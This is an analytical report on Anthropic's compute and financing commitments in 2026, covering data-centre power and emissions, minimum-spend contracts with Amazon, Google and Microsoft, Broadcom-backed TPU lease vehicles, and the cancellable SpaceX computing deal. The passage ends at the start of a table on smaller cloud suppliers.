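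The estimate depends heavily on how much of their capacity the data centres use. The study gives an average of 1,033 to 1,076 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for Anthropic's power. At that rate, 32 million tonnes a year implies an average draw of about 7.6 gigawatts. That is 80% of 9.6 gigawatts, so the estimate combines the highest figure for the sites with the top of Epoch AI's range for average consumption. At 60%, emissions would be about 24 million tonnes. But if the 9.6 gigawatts cover only the computing equipment, cooling and other overheads would bring the total back to about 31 million tonnes even at 60%.

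The study also assumes that all of this capacity will be online in 2028. A site that opens in the middle of that year would produce about half a year's emissions, and construction delays would lower the total further. But the estimate leaves out the contracted capacity with no known site.

The study also assumes that no renewable power already on the grid goes to Anthropic, because existing wind and solar farms will not produce more when a new customer arrives, so gas and coal plants have to. This is a reasonable way to estimate the short-term effect of new demand, but it makes one of the study's comparisons unfair. The study compares Anthropic's total with the emissions that Google, Microsoft and Meta reported for their electricity in 2025, about 33 million tonnes combined. Companies normally calculate such figures from the average mix of power on each local grid. At the average for the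 whole US grid, generating Anthropic's 7.6 gigawatts would emit about 23 million tonnes.

On-site gas generators will supply about a quarter of the power. Most are simple turbines and engines, which pollute more per unit of electricity than modern gas plants. At some planned sites, landlords or developers would pass fuel costs on to Anthropic with no cap, according to Global Data Center Hub's reading of the prospectus.

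### The generator purchase

Anthropic has begun to buy generators itself. In late September 2026 it agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, the Financial Times reported in November (summarised in Stan (2026), *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in Texas, had ordered the machines from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, then took over the orders and the installation work. Nobody has reported where the generators will go. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, expects them to be available within two years.

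After cooling and other overheads, 1.7 gigawatts could run about 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment, or less if Anthropic keeps some generators in reserve. The price is $2 billion per gigawatt, roughly 4% of the cost of building a gigawatt of data centre.

Anthropic probably paid for an earlier opening as much as for electricity. Parekh reports estimates that opening the Louisiana campus one month early could bring in $1.3 billion of extra revenue if all of its 245 megawatts served customers. That is about $5 billion per gigawatt for each month saved. The estimate is generous because Anthropic also uses chips for training and has other costs. But even half that revenue would cover the price of generators that let a site open a month earlier.

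### What holds up delivery

The biggest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Getting power to the site is often harder than building the data centre. Anthropic has written that connecting one to the grid often requires new or upgraded transmission lines or substations. A site that already has a large grid connection and its permits is therefore worth far more than empty land.

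This is why former bitcoin miners such as TeraWulf, Riot and Hut 8 appear among Anthropic's suppliers. They hold power rights at sites that the big cloud companies missed or passed over, including old aluminium smelters. Working with several developers also lets Anthropic have many sites under construction at the same time. Some data centres may get connected to the grid sooner if their operators agree to switch them off during a few hours of peak demand each year.

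Parts are another bottleneck. Anthropic's prospectus warns that transformers, turbines, generators and substations can take years to obtain, Hong reports, and that their makers face tariffs and limited production capacity. Memory chips are also in short supply. Broadcom doesn't supply these to its customers, so its accelerators can arrive before the memory they need. Tan said that late building shells also cause delays, and that Broadcom had kept its sales forecast cautious partly because customers might not be able to install everything it could ship.

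Local opposition has also grown, and data centres became an issue in the 2026 US elections. In February, The Decoder linked this opposition to pledges by Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI on electricity costs. Anthropic promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause. Its pledge may answer complaints about bills, but it doesn't address noise, air pollution or land use.

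An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* argues that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller AI company because it uses so many suppliers. Having many suppliers helps when one site is late, but much less if transformers or memory chips are scarce everywhere.

Some projects also need financing or approvals before they can go ahead. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists $213.8 billion of arrangements in the amended prospectus that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that carry termination rights. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027, and nearly all the rest is due later. The largest yearly increase in Measured AI's schedule is in 2028.

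## Minimum-spend contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft a combined minimum of $276.2 billion for computing between 2026 and 2036, even if it leaves much of their capacity unused. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up the three minimums from the prospectus amendment of 2 November 2026. They make up about 31% of the purchase and lease obligations in that amendment.

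### How a minimum-spend commitment works

A customer with a minimum-spend commitment pays for capacity as it uses it. If it has paid less than the agreed minimum by the end of the period, it also owes the difference, called the shortfall payment.

A fixed purchase is stricter than a minimum-spend contract, because the customer must buy exactly the stated quantity at the stated price. An option is much looser, because the customer can buy on agreed terms but doesn't have to, often in return for a fee.

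In an invented example, a company signs a five-year contract with a cloud supplier that charges $2 an hour per chip. The contract could be a minimum-spend commitment of $10 billion, a fixed purchase of $10 billion of capacity, or a free option to buy up to $12 billion of capacity. The table compares what the company pays this supplier in each case.

| Value of capacity the company needs | Minimum-spend commitment | Fixed purchase | Option |
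|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | $12 billion | $10 billion, with $2 billion of capacity still to find | $12 billion |
| $7 billion | $7 billion for use plus a $3 billion shortfall payment | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| None | $10 billion shortfall payment | $10 billion | Nothing |

In the middle row, the company uses 3.5 billion chip-hours, and the shortfall payment raises its cost per hour from $2 to about $2.86. A shortfall is in effect a price increase, and it is most likely to happen when demand is weak. If the supplier checks spending every year instead of once at the end of the contract, a slow first year costs the company money even if later years make up for it.

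Customers accept these terms to get a better price and a firmer claim on scarce capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half its compute bill, on capacity under short-term commitments. It told investors that this capacity cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

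### The three contracts

The dollar amounts in the table come from company announcements and from three versions of Anthropic's share-sale document. Each amount from the share-sale document is the minimum spend over the whole contract.

| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 23 October 2025, expanded 6 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 18 November 2025 |
| Main AI chips | TPUs | Trainium | Nvidia GPUs |
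| Announced capacity | Well over 1 gigawatt, then 5 more | Up to 5 gigawatts | Up to 1 gigawatt |
| Announced price | "Tens of billions" in 2025, none in 2026 | More than $100 billion | $30 billion |
| Draft prospectus (reported 29 September 2026) | $111.1 billion | $110 billion | $31.4 billion |
| Prospectus (26 October 2026) | $114.5 billion | $110.0 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Amendment (2 November 2026) | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion | $44.9 billion |
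| Period | April 2026 to July 2033 | May 2026 to April 2036 | November 2026 to May or June 2033 |
| Average per year | $16.5 billion | $11.0 billion | $6.7 billion |

**Google.** Anthropic and Google signed this contract in March 2026 and kept amending it through October, which probably explains why the minimum rose twice in about five weeks. Sean calls it a hosting deal, so some of the money may pay Google to house and run TPUs that Anthropic leases through Broadcom. In that case, Anthropic would pay for the chips separately.

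The minimum is far below the $200 billion that news reports gave for Google in May. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the prospectus does not establish whether the two figures cover the same agreements. The reports may still be right, because the $200 billion may have included chips from Broadcom, or spending that Anthropic expected but had not guaranteed.

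Anthropic has also committed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other providers for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices, how much capacity arrives, how Anthropic deploys it and whether the parties meet certain conditions. This estimate is not included in Anthropic's table of obligations or in the $121.3 billion. If Google supplied most of the capacity, Anthropic's payments to Google could be about twice the current minimum.

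**Amazon.** Anthropic announced in April that it would spend "more than $100 billion", and all three versions of the share-sale document put the figure at at least $110 billion. This most likely covers the whole contract, including what Anthropic has already paid, because a remaining balance would have shrunk between versions as Anthropic paid its bills from May onwards.

As the comparison with Nscale's price showed, a sum of this size would pay for far less than 5 gigawatts over ten years. The minimum spend therefore seems to cover only a modest part of the announced capacity. Anthropic has something closer to an option on the rest, since it would pay only for what it took.

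Anthropic's minimum spend with Microsoft changed the most, rising 43% from $31.4 billion in the draft prospectus to $44.9 billion in the public one. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic has since ordered some of the extra capacity it announced alongside the original $30 billion. The new minimum of $6.7 billion a year would pay for only about 0.4 gigawatts at the going rate for a full service on Nvidia's newest systems, which is about $16 billion per gigawatt per year.

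The Microsoft contract ends in May 2033, according to Zinner and a Reuters report, carried by KSL, on the draft prospectus. Sean, working from the amendment, gives June. The extra month barely affects the yearly average.

The three minimums together rose from $252.5 billion in the draft prospectus to $269.4 billion in October and $276.2 billion in November. In the reconstruction of the tally, the same three companies account for about $330 billion. The difference comes entirely from Google, since the minimums for Amazon and Microsoft are higher than their amounts in the reconstruction.

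Minimums are also easy to misread when compared with other kinds of commitment. *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026) reported that more of Anthropic's computing deals by value go to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft. But the SpaceX figure of $120.5 billion is the maximum under a deal that either side can end early, while Amazon's $110 billion is a minimum, so Amazon could easily end up with more than SpaceX.

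### Ending a contract early

According to Zinner, Anthropic can end one of these contracts early only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it (an "uncured material breach"). Anthropic would still owe the minimum if demand for Claude fell, another supplier offered a lower price or a better chip came out.

Anthropic wrote in the draft prospectus, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," and said similar terms apply to Amazon. In the public version, it wrote that these payments are subject to certain adjustments and exceptions. Those could matter a great deal if, for instance, they lower the minimum when Google or Amazon delivers late.

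The Microsoft contract also requires a minimum spend regardless of use, but Microsoft supplies the capacity in separate blocks, or tranches, and Anthropic can cancel a tranche that Microsoft has not delivered. The contract therefore looks more like a series of fixed purchases, each of which becomes hard to cancel once the machines are ready.

Anthropic can still decide where to run its work. If its total need for computing fell by a fifth, it would make sense to cut suppliers with no minimum or short notice periods first, and to keep sending work to Google and Amazon until it had reached their minimums. The large minimums therefore put more of the risk of a downturn on Anthropic's other suppliers, though the cost of moving software between chip families limits how much work Anthropic can shift.

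### Paying before the capacity arrives

A minimum-spend contract can require Anthropic to pay for capacity it does not use without requiring it to pay for capacity that has not been delivered. Sean argues that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity. The right to cancel undelivered tranches supports this for Microsoft. For Google and Amazon it is more of an inference, but a reasonable one, because Anthropic would be unlikely to sign a contract that let a supplier deliver a year late and still charge it for the missing capacity.

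Payments to Google and Amazon are likely to start well below the yearly averages in the table and rise later. Google's minimum began in April 2026, but the TPU capacity that Anthropic announced that month was due to start only in 2027. Spending in the first months must therefore be for other capacity, such as the gigawatt or more that Google had promised for 2026. Amazon's period began in May, when Amazon and Anthropic expected to have nearly 1 of the 5 gigawatts running by the end of the year.

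Microsoft's minimum began in November 2026, a year after the announcement. Delays are possible there too, since Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. If the delay affected Anthropic's tranches, Anthropic could wait for them or cancel, and cancelling would presumably reduce the $44.9 billion.

### What the suppliers report as backlog

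The cloud companies report these contracts as backlog, which is money that customers have agreed to pay for services the supplier has not yet provided. Backlog grows when a customer signs a contract and shrinks as the supplier delivers. A minimum-spend contract generally adds around the minimum, because the supplier has no right to anything more.

Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of $578 billion at the end of September 2026, more than double that of a year earlier, according to an account of the company's earnings call (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Customers' commitments to spend on Trainium and Graviton, Amazon's own chips, had grown more than twentyfold. Anthropic's April contract covers both, so it probably accounts for a good part of that growth.

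Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals about 19% of the backlog. Anthropic's true share could be somewhat different:

- The minimum covers the whole contract from May 2026, while the backlog leaves out anything Amazon had delivered by the end of September. At an even $11 billion a year, that would be about $4.6 billion, which lowers the share to about 18%.
- Anthropic may have other contracts with Amazon that add to the backlog but not to this minimum.
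- The backlog leaves out whatever Anthropic spends above the minimum, and that could be most of the money if it takes anything close to 5 gigawatts.

The suppliers' accounts can't settle the question. Cape Fear Advisors found that neither Google nor Amazon lists its Anthropic deal separately in its filings. The Google deal appears only as part of a cloud backlog in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and Amazon refers to an "amended commercial arrangement". Google's backlog is especially hard to compare with Anthropic's minimum because, for example, it could later include some of the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, once the parties agree on the amount and the price.

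Amazon has a legal right to the $110 billion in its backlog from Anthropic, but that right is worth less if Anthropic runs short of money. Anthropic's own backlog is much smaller, at about $10.8 billion in June 2026 by Kahn's estimate, because many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

Amazon's contract matters more to its future growth than to its current sales. It averages $11 billion a year, about 6% of the $184 billion in annualised revenue that Amazon's cloud business reported for the third quarter. Google's contract is worth 50% more per year.

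### The same companies sell Claude

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Amazon offers it through Bedrock and Google through Vertex AI, services that give businesses access to models from several developers. Microsoft sells it through Azure. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it contracts directly with the customer and pays the cloud company a fee, Rijo reports.

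Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That share comes to about $7.8 billion, so each percentage point in fees on those sales would have cost Anthropic about $78 million.

A bank that already keeps its data with Amazon can add Claude to its existing bill without approving a new supplier, and Anthropic reaches the bank without having to find it. The cloud company gets a fee on top of what Anthropic pays it for computing.

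If fewer businesses bought Claude through Bedrock in a downturn, Amazon would collect less in fees but could still demand its minimum from Anthropic, whose commitment runs until 2036. If those businesses switched to another model on Bedrock, Amazon might not lose much in fees. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight roughly equal frontier models within two to three years, and thinks most companies will use several of them.

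## Chips leased through Broadcom and the debt that pays for them

Anthropic also leases Google's TPUs through Broadcom and uses them outside Google's cloud, in data centres that it rents from other companies. In the draft prospectus, which Reuters reported on in September 2026, Anthropic put the lease payments at $161.2 billion, well above its minimum commitment to Google Cloud. Neither side may cancel the leases unless the other defaults.

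Most of the money is for one contract, a five-year lease of TPU capacity for $125.2 billion, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report of 1 October 2026. If that covers all of the roughly 3.5 gigawatts due through Broadcom from 2027, the rent is $35.8 billion per gigawatt over five years, or about $7.2 billion a year. The other $36 billion is probably the rent on an earlier order of slightly more than 1 gigawatt, because the price per gigawatt would be about the same. Adding a powered building brings the total to about $9.2 billion per gigawatt a year before running costs, compared with about $16 billion for a full service on Nvidia's newest systems.

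### How a TPU reaches Anthropic

A leased TPU passes through more hands than one in Google's cloud:

1. Google designs the chip and the software that runs on it.
2. Broadcom turns the design into a layout that a factory can produce. According to Tom's Hardware, it also supplies the packaging, the power management and the circuits that move data between chips.
3. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the chips.
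4. A special-purpose vehicle borrows money, buys the finished racks and owns them.
5. The vehicle leases the racks to Anthropic for five years and repays its lenders from the rent.
6. The racks go into data centres that Anthropic rents under separate contracts. Fluidstack provides the sites for the first gigawatt, which Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* places in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

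Accounts differ on who sells the racks to the vehicle. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes the first vehicle as paying Google. Google's finance chief has said that Google's cloud backlog includes agreements to sell TPU hardware. In a later deal, the vehicle will buy accelerators and networking equipment from Broadcom. Google and Broadcom presumably both earn money on each rack either way.

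### The Apollo and Blackstone vehicle

Apollo and Blackstone, two investment firms that each manage more than $1 trillion, led the financing of Anthropic's first gigawatt of leased chips. Broadcom (2026) announced the $35 billion deal on 9 June.

The vehicle borrows in three layers, called tranches. If money runs short, the senior tranches get paid before the junior one, so senior lenders accept a lower interest rate. A small amount of equity absorbs losses before any of the lenders do. The debt figures in the table come from Epoch AI and the equity figure from Cape Fear Advisors.

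| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 senior notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 senior notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B junior notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity, held by Apollo | About $0.8 billion | None | No |

The debt totals $34.5 billion. While Apollo and Blackstone were still looking for lenders, Augment reported $25 billion of A2 notes and a total of roughly $36 billion, which is why some sources put the deal at $35 billion and others at $36 billion.

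Broadcom backs the $30 billion of senior notes, but its maximum exposure is $29 billion. News reports had estimated $30 billion to $31 billion and described the exact limit as undisclosed. Cape Fear Advisors found the $29 billion figure in Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to 3 May, which refers to Anthropic only as "a customer". The maximum is probably below $30 billion because Anthropic starts paying rent before the last racks arrive, so the vehicle should have repaid some of its earlier loans by the time it draws the last ones.

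Broadcom's support makes the borrowing cheaper. The A2 notes pay 2.75 percentage points less than the B notes, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper limit on what the support is worth, because A2 lenders are also paid before B lenders and would accept a lower rate even without the support.

### Why the debt is not on Anthropic's balance sheet

Augment reported before the deal closed that the parties intended to keep the vehicle's debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. Under US accounting rules, a company must include a vehicle like this in its own accounts if it both directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and bears its losses or receives its gains. The contracts divide these roles. Apollo sponsors the vehicle and takes the first losses, Broadcom backs most of the debt, and Anthropic leases the chips.

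Once a lease begins, the lessee records a liability for the present value of the payments it still owes. Anthropic's balance sheet will therefore show a large debt-like item for the chips. The vehicle's loans and Broadcom's guarantee will not appear on it, so Forkast's description of the whole arrangement as "off-balance-sheet" is only partly correct.

Accounting was only one reason to use a vehicle. In November 2025 Anthropic's annualised revenue was only about a quarter of what the vehicle would later borrow. Cape Fear Advisors accept that a company at that stage could not have raised that much from shares and ordinary loans.

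A separate vehicle also makes the risk easier to price. Its lenders have a claim on specific racks and a known stream of rent, and Broadcom can set when its support starts and how much it could owe.

### The second vehicle

Forkast reported that Anthropic's vehicles had taken on $71 billion of chip-lease debt in about 60 days. That total seems to count the Apollo and Blackstone deal twice, since it is the sum of two figures for that deal, $35 billion and $36 billion.

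A second deal followed on 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic made its prospectus public. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new special-purpose vehicle that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. The debt is divided into first-lien and second-lien debt. A lien is a lender's claim on an asset, and first-lien lenders are paid first. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* puts the first-lien debt at about $43.5 billion, citing two people familiar with the deal.

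| | June 2026 vehicle | October 2026 vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
| Lead financiers | Apollo, Blackstone | Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley, Blackstone |
| Senior debt | $30 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Junior debt | $4.5 billion | About $19.5 billion |
| Broadcom's maximum support | $29 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Deliveries begin | Mid-2026 | 2027 |

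Debt without Broadcom's support makes up about 31% of the October deal, compared with 13% of the June one. Lenders may have become more confident in Anthropic as its revenue grew, or Broadcom may have wanted to limit what it guaranteed.

The $63 billion that Semafor reported in May was the amount Anthropic would pay Broadcom. The October total happens to be the same, but it is the amount a financing vehicle will borrow.

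More deals of this kind are likely. At the June deal's cost per gigawatt, $63 billion would buy at least 1.8 gigawatts, or about half of what Broadcom is due to supply from 2027. In August, before the second deal, *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (Deutscher, 2026) covered a report that the company wanted considerably more financing than it eventually announced.

The June deal was the first under a much larger Broadcom plan, the AI XPV Platform, which is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of its equipment through 2028 for AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the June deal's cost per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost up to $690 billion. The 20 gigawatts are a goal, since the announcement gives a dollar amount only for the first $35 billion. The October announcement mentions neither the platform nor Apollo, so Broadcom may finance some orders outside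 the platform.

### Paying the rent with notes

Broadcom has also agreed to finance Anthropic's rent on leased equipment by accepting notes instead of cash. Notes are promises to repay a sum later with interest. Under the agreement, which took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, but only to cover the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under an equipment lease. Broadcom pays out no cash under the agreement. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the terms, which Anthropic published alongside its prospectus.

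The full $42 billion would cover about a third of the $125.2 billion lease. Notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the agreement. Interest is added to the amount owed each quarter, so it compounds.

Suppose Anthropic pays $1 billion of rent with a note at 9%. The quarterly rate is 2.25%, so Anthropic owes $1.0225 billion after three months. After five years, or 20 quarters, it owes $1 billion × 1.0225²⁰, which is about $1.56 billion.

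| Years after issue | Owed at 9% | Owed at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
| 2 | $1.19 billion | $1.29 billion |
| 3 | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 4 | $1.43 billion | $1.67 billion |
| 5 | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

The cost of using the whole $42 billion depends on how early Anthropic draws it. If Anthropic issued equal amounts of notes every quarter for five years at 9%, it would owe about $52 billion at the end. If rent were level and Anthropic paid all of it in notes from the start, it would use up the $42 billion in less than two years and owe about $60 billion by the end of the fifth year. Both estimates assume that Anthropic repays nothing during the five years and that added interest doesn't count toward the $42 billion limit.

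The notes are an expensive way to borrow. Their 9% rate is higher than the 8.5% that junior lenders to the June vehicle receive without any support from Broadcom. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, and lenders usually accept a lower rate in exchange for that right. Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the contracts it published, so the effect on other shareholders is hard to estimate. KSL mentioned a possible valuation of $2 trillion before the share sale. At that valuation, $60 billion of notes would convert into about 3% of the company.

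Anthropic therefore has good reason to pay rent in cash when it can. It said in the draft prospectus that it did not expect to issue any notes before its shares began trading. The notes are most useful if chips arrive well before the revenue they are supposed to produce. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, similarly said in September that Broadcom was helping two leading AI labs "bridge the gap" between their current cash flow and their upfront investments, SiliconANGLE reported.

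If Anthropic paid the rent in notes on chips that a vehicle owned, the vehicle would still need cash to pay its lenders. Broadcom would presumably have to supply that cash itself or find someone who would. The agreement allows Broadcom to bring in a financing partner.

Broadcom also has some protection. In April 2026 Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more in certain circumstances.

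### What would happen in a default

Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus that some payment or performance defaults could make a large part of its lease obligations due immediately. The same defaults could limit its use of the $42 billion of notes to cover those payments. The 13% rate suggests that Anthropic could still issue notes after some breaches, but it cannot count on being able to in a serious crisis.

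For the June vehicle, Broadcom's two main options would be to take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Taking over the lease would keep rent going to the lenders but leave Broadcom with more than a gigawatt of chips to use or rent out. The money from a sale would go to the senior lenders first, and Broadcom would cover what they were still owed, up to its limit.

The next table shows who would lose money at different sale prices. It assumes the worst moment for a default, with all $34.5 billion borrowed and none repaid. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

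| Sale price of the racks | Loss to Apollo's equity | Loss to junior lenders | Payment by Broadcom | Loss to senior lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 29 | 1 |

The racks would have to lose about 15% of their original cost before Broadcom paid anything. Senior lenders would lose money only if the racks were nearly worthless or Broadcom could not pay. The October vehicle has a larger share of junior debt, so a sale would have to fall about 31% short of the amount borrowed before Broadcom owed anything.

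If Anthropic defaulted later, less debt would remain but the chips would be older, so the losses would depend on whether the chips lose value faster than Anthropic pays down the debt. If the June vehicle repays all its tranches in equal steps over five years and Anthropic defaults after two, the vehicle still owes $20.7 billion, of which $18 billion is senior. If the racks then sell for half their original cost of about $35 billion, the junior lenders lose their remaining $2.7 billion and Broadcom pays around $0.4 billion. If they sell for a quarter of that cost, Broadcom pays more than $9 billion.

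### What the chips would be worth

Nobody has published a resale value for these racks, although that value determines how much Broadcom could recover. Cape Fear Advisors looked for one in the filings of the companies involved and found none.

The chips would probably sell for a low price in a default. Fewer companies have programs written for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips, and the used racks would compete with the many gigawatts of newer equipment that Broadcom plans to ship by 2028. Anthropic is also most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, which is when other companies would have the least use for its chips.

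A buyer might still pay well for the racks if computing capacity remained as scarce as in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic paid a premium for short-term capacity. Google would be an obvious buyer because it already runs TPUs on a huge scale. The racks would also be worth more if they could stay in place, with power and cooling connected, but the buyer would then need the lease on the building too.

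Lenders may depend on the chips' value even if Anthropic never misses a payment. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at an average interest rate of about 6% would take roughly $40 billion. If the rent on the first gigawatt is only $36 billion, the vehicle would still owe about $5 billion when the lease ended, and the racks would have to be worth about 14% of their original cost to cover it. This calculation is rough because the $36 billion comes from subtracting one reported lease total from another, but it suggests that the vehicle could repay its debt without getting a very high price for five-year-old chips.

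### Hidden debt and ageing collateral

Critics say these deals hide how much Anthropic has effectively borrowed, and in the summer of 2026 that was a reasonable complaint. Cape Fear Advisors had to combine filings and announcements from several companies to describe the June vehicle, even though each company had followed the disclosure rules. The prospectus has since resolved much of this by disclosing the leases, the notes and the risk that payments could fall due early. Five years of rent that Anthropic cannot cancel still strains its cash much as a loan would.

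The other criticism is that lenders are relying on collateral that ages quickly. Broadcom's support is the main answer, and a good one for senior lenders. The credit-rating company Moody's has described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies. 김 (2026), in *브로드컴 ② 430억달러 보증 부담에도 월가 "위험 제한적, 상승 여력 크다"*, reports that Wall Street analysts saw the October guarantee of up to $43 billion as a limited risk to Broadcom.

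But that risk grows with each deal. The two guarantees come to as much as $72.5 billion, and the notes could bring Broadcom's total exposure to $114.5 billion, about the same as the $115 billion of AI chip revenue it projects for its 2027 financial year. The total overstates the likely loss because it doesn't subtract what Broadcom could recover from the chips, and because the June guarantee should be shrinking by the time the October vehicle has borrowed all its money.

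Broadcom, the guarantor, could also get into trouble at the same time as Anthropic. Reuters expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027, so a default by Anthropic would cut Broadcom's sales just as Broadcom had to pay Anthropic's lenders. This overlap is part of the wider charge that AI suppliers are financing their own customers. Moody's warned that the risk to Broadcom would increase if it took on several such deals in a short period, and Broadcom's first two came less than five months apart.

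## Rented capacity from SpaceX, smaller cloud companies and data-centre landlords

Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, under agreements that run into 2029. But from early 2027 either company can give 90 days' notice to end them, so Anthropic might pay only a small part of that sum. Its contracts with smaller cloud companies and data-centre landlords mostly last much longer, from six to twenty years. Some of these suppliers still have to borrow most of the money to build the capacity they have sold.

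### The SpaceX contract

The SpaceX deal started out much smaller, at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the three-year total, which Anthropic would pay only if neither side left early.

SpaceX's final share-sale document, dated 12 June, gave fuller exit terms, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). Neither side could give notice in the first three months, and notice then took 90 days to take effect. Anthropic was therefore bound until about early November. Musk called the arrangement a 180-day lease and wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

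Those first six months would have cost Anthropic between $5 billion and $7.5 billion, depending on the size of its discount in May and June. From August, it would have owed only the next 90 days of payments at any time, which come to $3.75 billion, or about 8% of the headline price.

A company selling shares must publish any contract on which its business substantially depends. In late May, staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC, asked SpaceX about its agreements with Anthropic. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on them, because the exit clause let either side leave and because it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

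The maximum price then rose to $84.5 billion in Anthropic's draft prospectus in September, with the notice period still at 90 days, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The public prospectus raised the maximum to $120.5 billion a month later. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver all the capacity by December, and the fee will then be about $3.1 billion a month. The deal now has two agreements, which neither company can cancel until January and March 2027 respectively, and cancelling then takes a further 90 days' notice.

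| | June 2026 terms | October 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | $42.5 billion to $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |
| Owed until the earliest exit | $5 billion to $7.5 billion, from May 2026 | $12 billion to $19 billion, from December 2026 |
| Owed during a later notice period | $3.75 billion | $9.3 billion |

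The range of $12 billion to $19 billion is wide because the prospectus gives only a combined monthly fee for the two agreements. The range assumes that Anthropic pays the full fee from December and gives notice on the earliest possible day. Even the upper end is less than a sixth of the maximum. Anthropic can cancel all of the SpaceX capacity, but none of it before 2027.

Anthropic may never reach the maximum, even if it stays in the agreements. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that at $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would take until the second half of 2029 to spend $120.5 billion. Either the agreements now run past May 2029 or the "up to" figure is more than Anthropic will spend.

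While the contract lasts, its full fee comes to about $37 billion a year, more than the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums, which together average about $34 billion a year.

In its accounts, SpaceX attributes 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.03 billion, to a customer it calls "Customer B". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, relays a Bloomberg report that Customer B is Anthropic. Rijo puts Anthropic's short-term compute at $5.0 billion in the same quarter, so SpaceX probably accounts for nearly all of it.

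If so, SpaceX is also the main reason that this compute costs Anthropic significantly more than its multi-year capacity. SpaceX wanted the short contract, so Anthropic seems to have paid the premium mostly for machines it could use at once, rather than for the right to leave, which customers often pay extra for.

The right to end the contract helps Anthropic most when computing is plentiful and cheap. When computing is scarce, SpaceX has the advantage because it could threaten to end the contract unless Anthropic pays more. Anthropic could not get a replacement data centre built in 90 days. The one it booked from Nscale in August 2026, for example, is not expected to open until late 2027.

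### Smaller cloud companies

Anthropic has also signed contracts with at least five smaller cloud companies, worth roughly $108 billion in total. The table lists these companies and two landlords, with a dash where a figure is missing.

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
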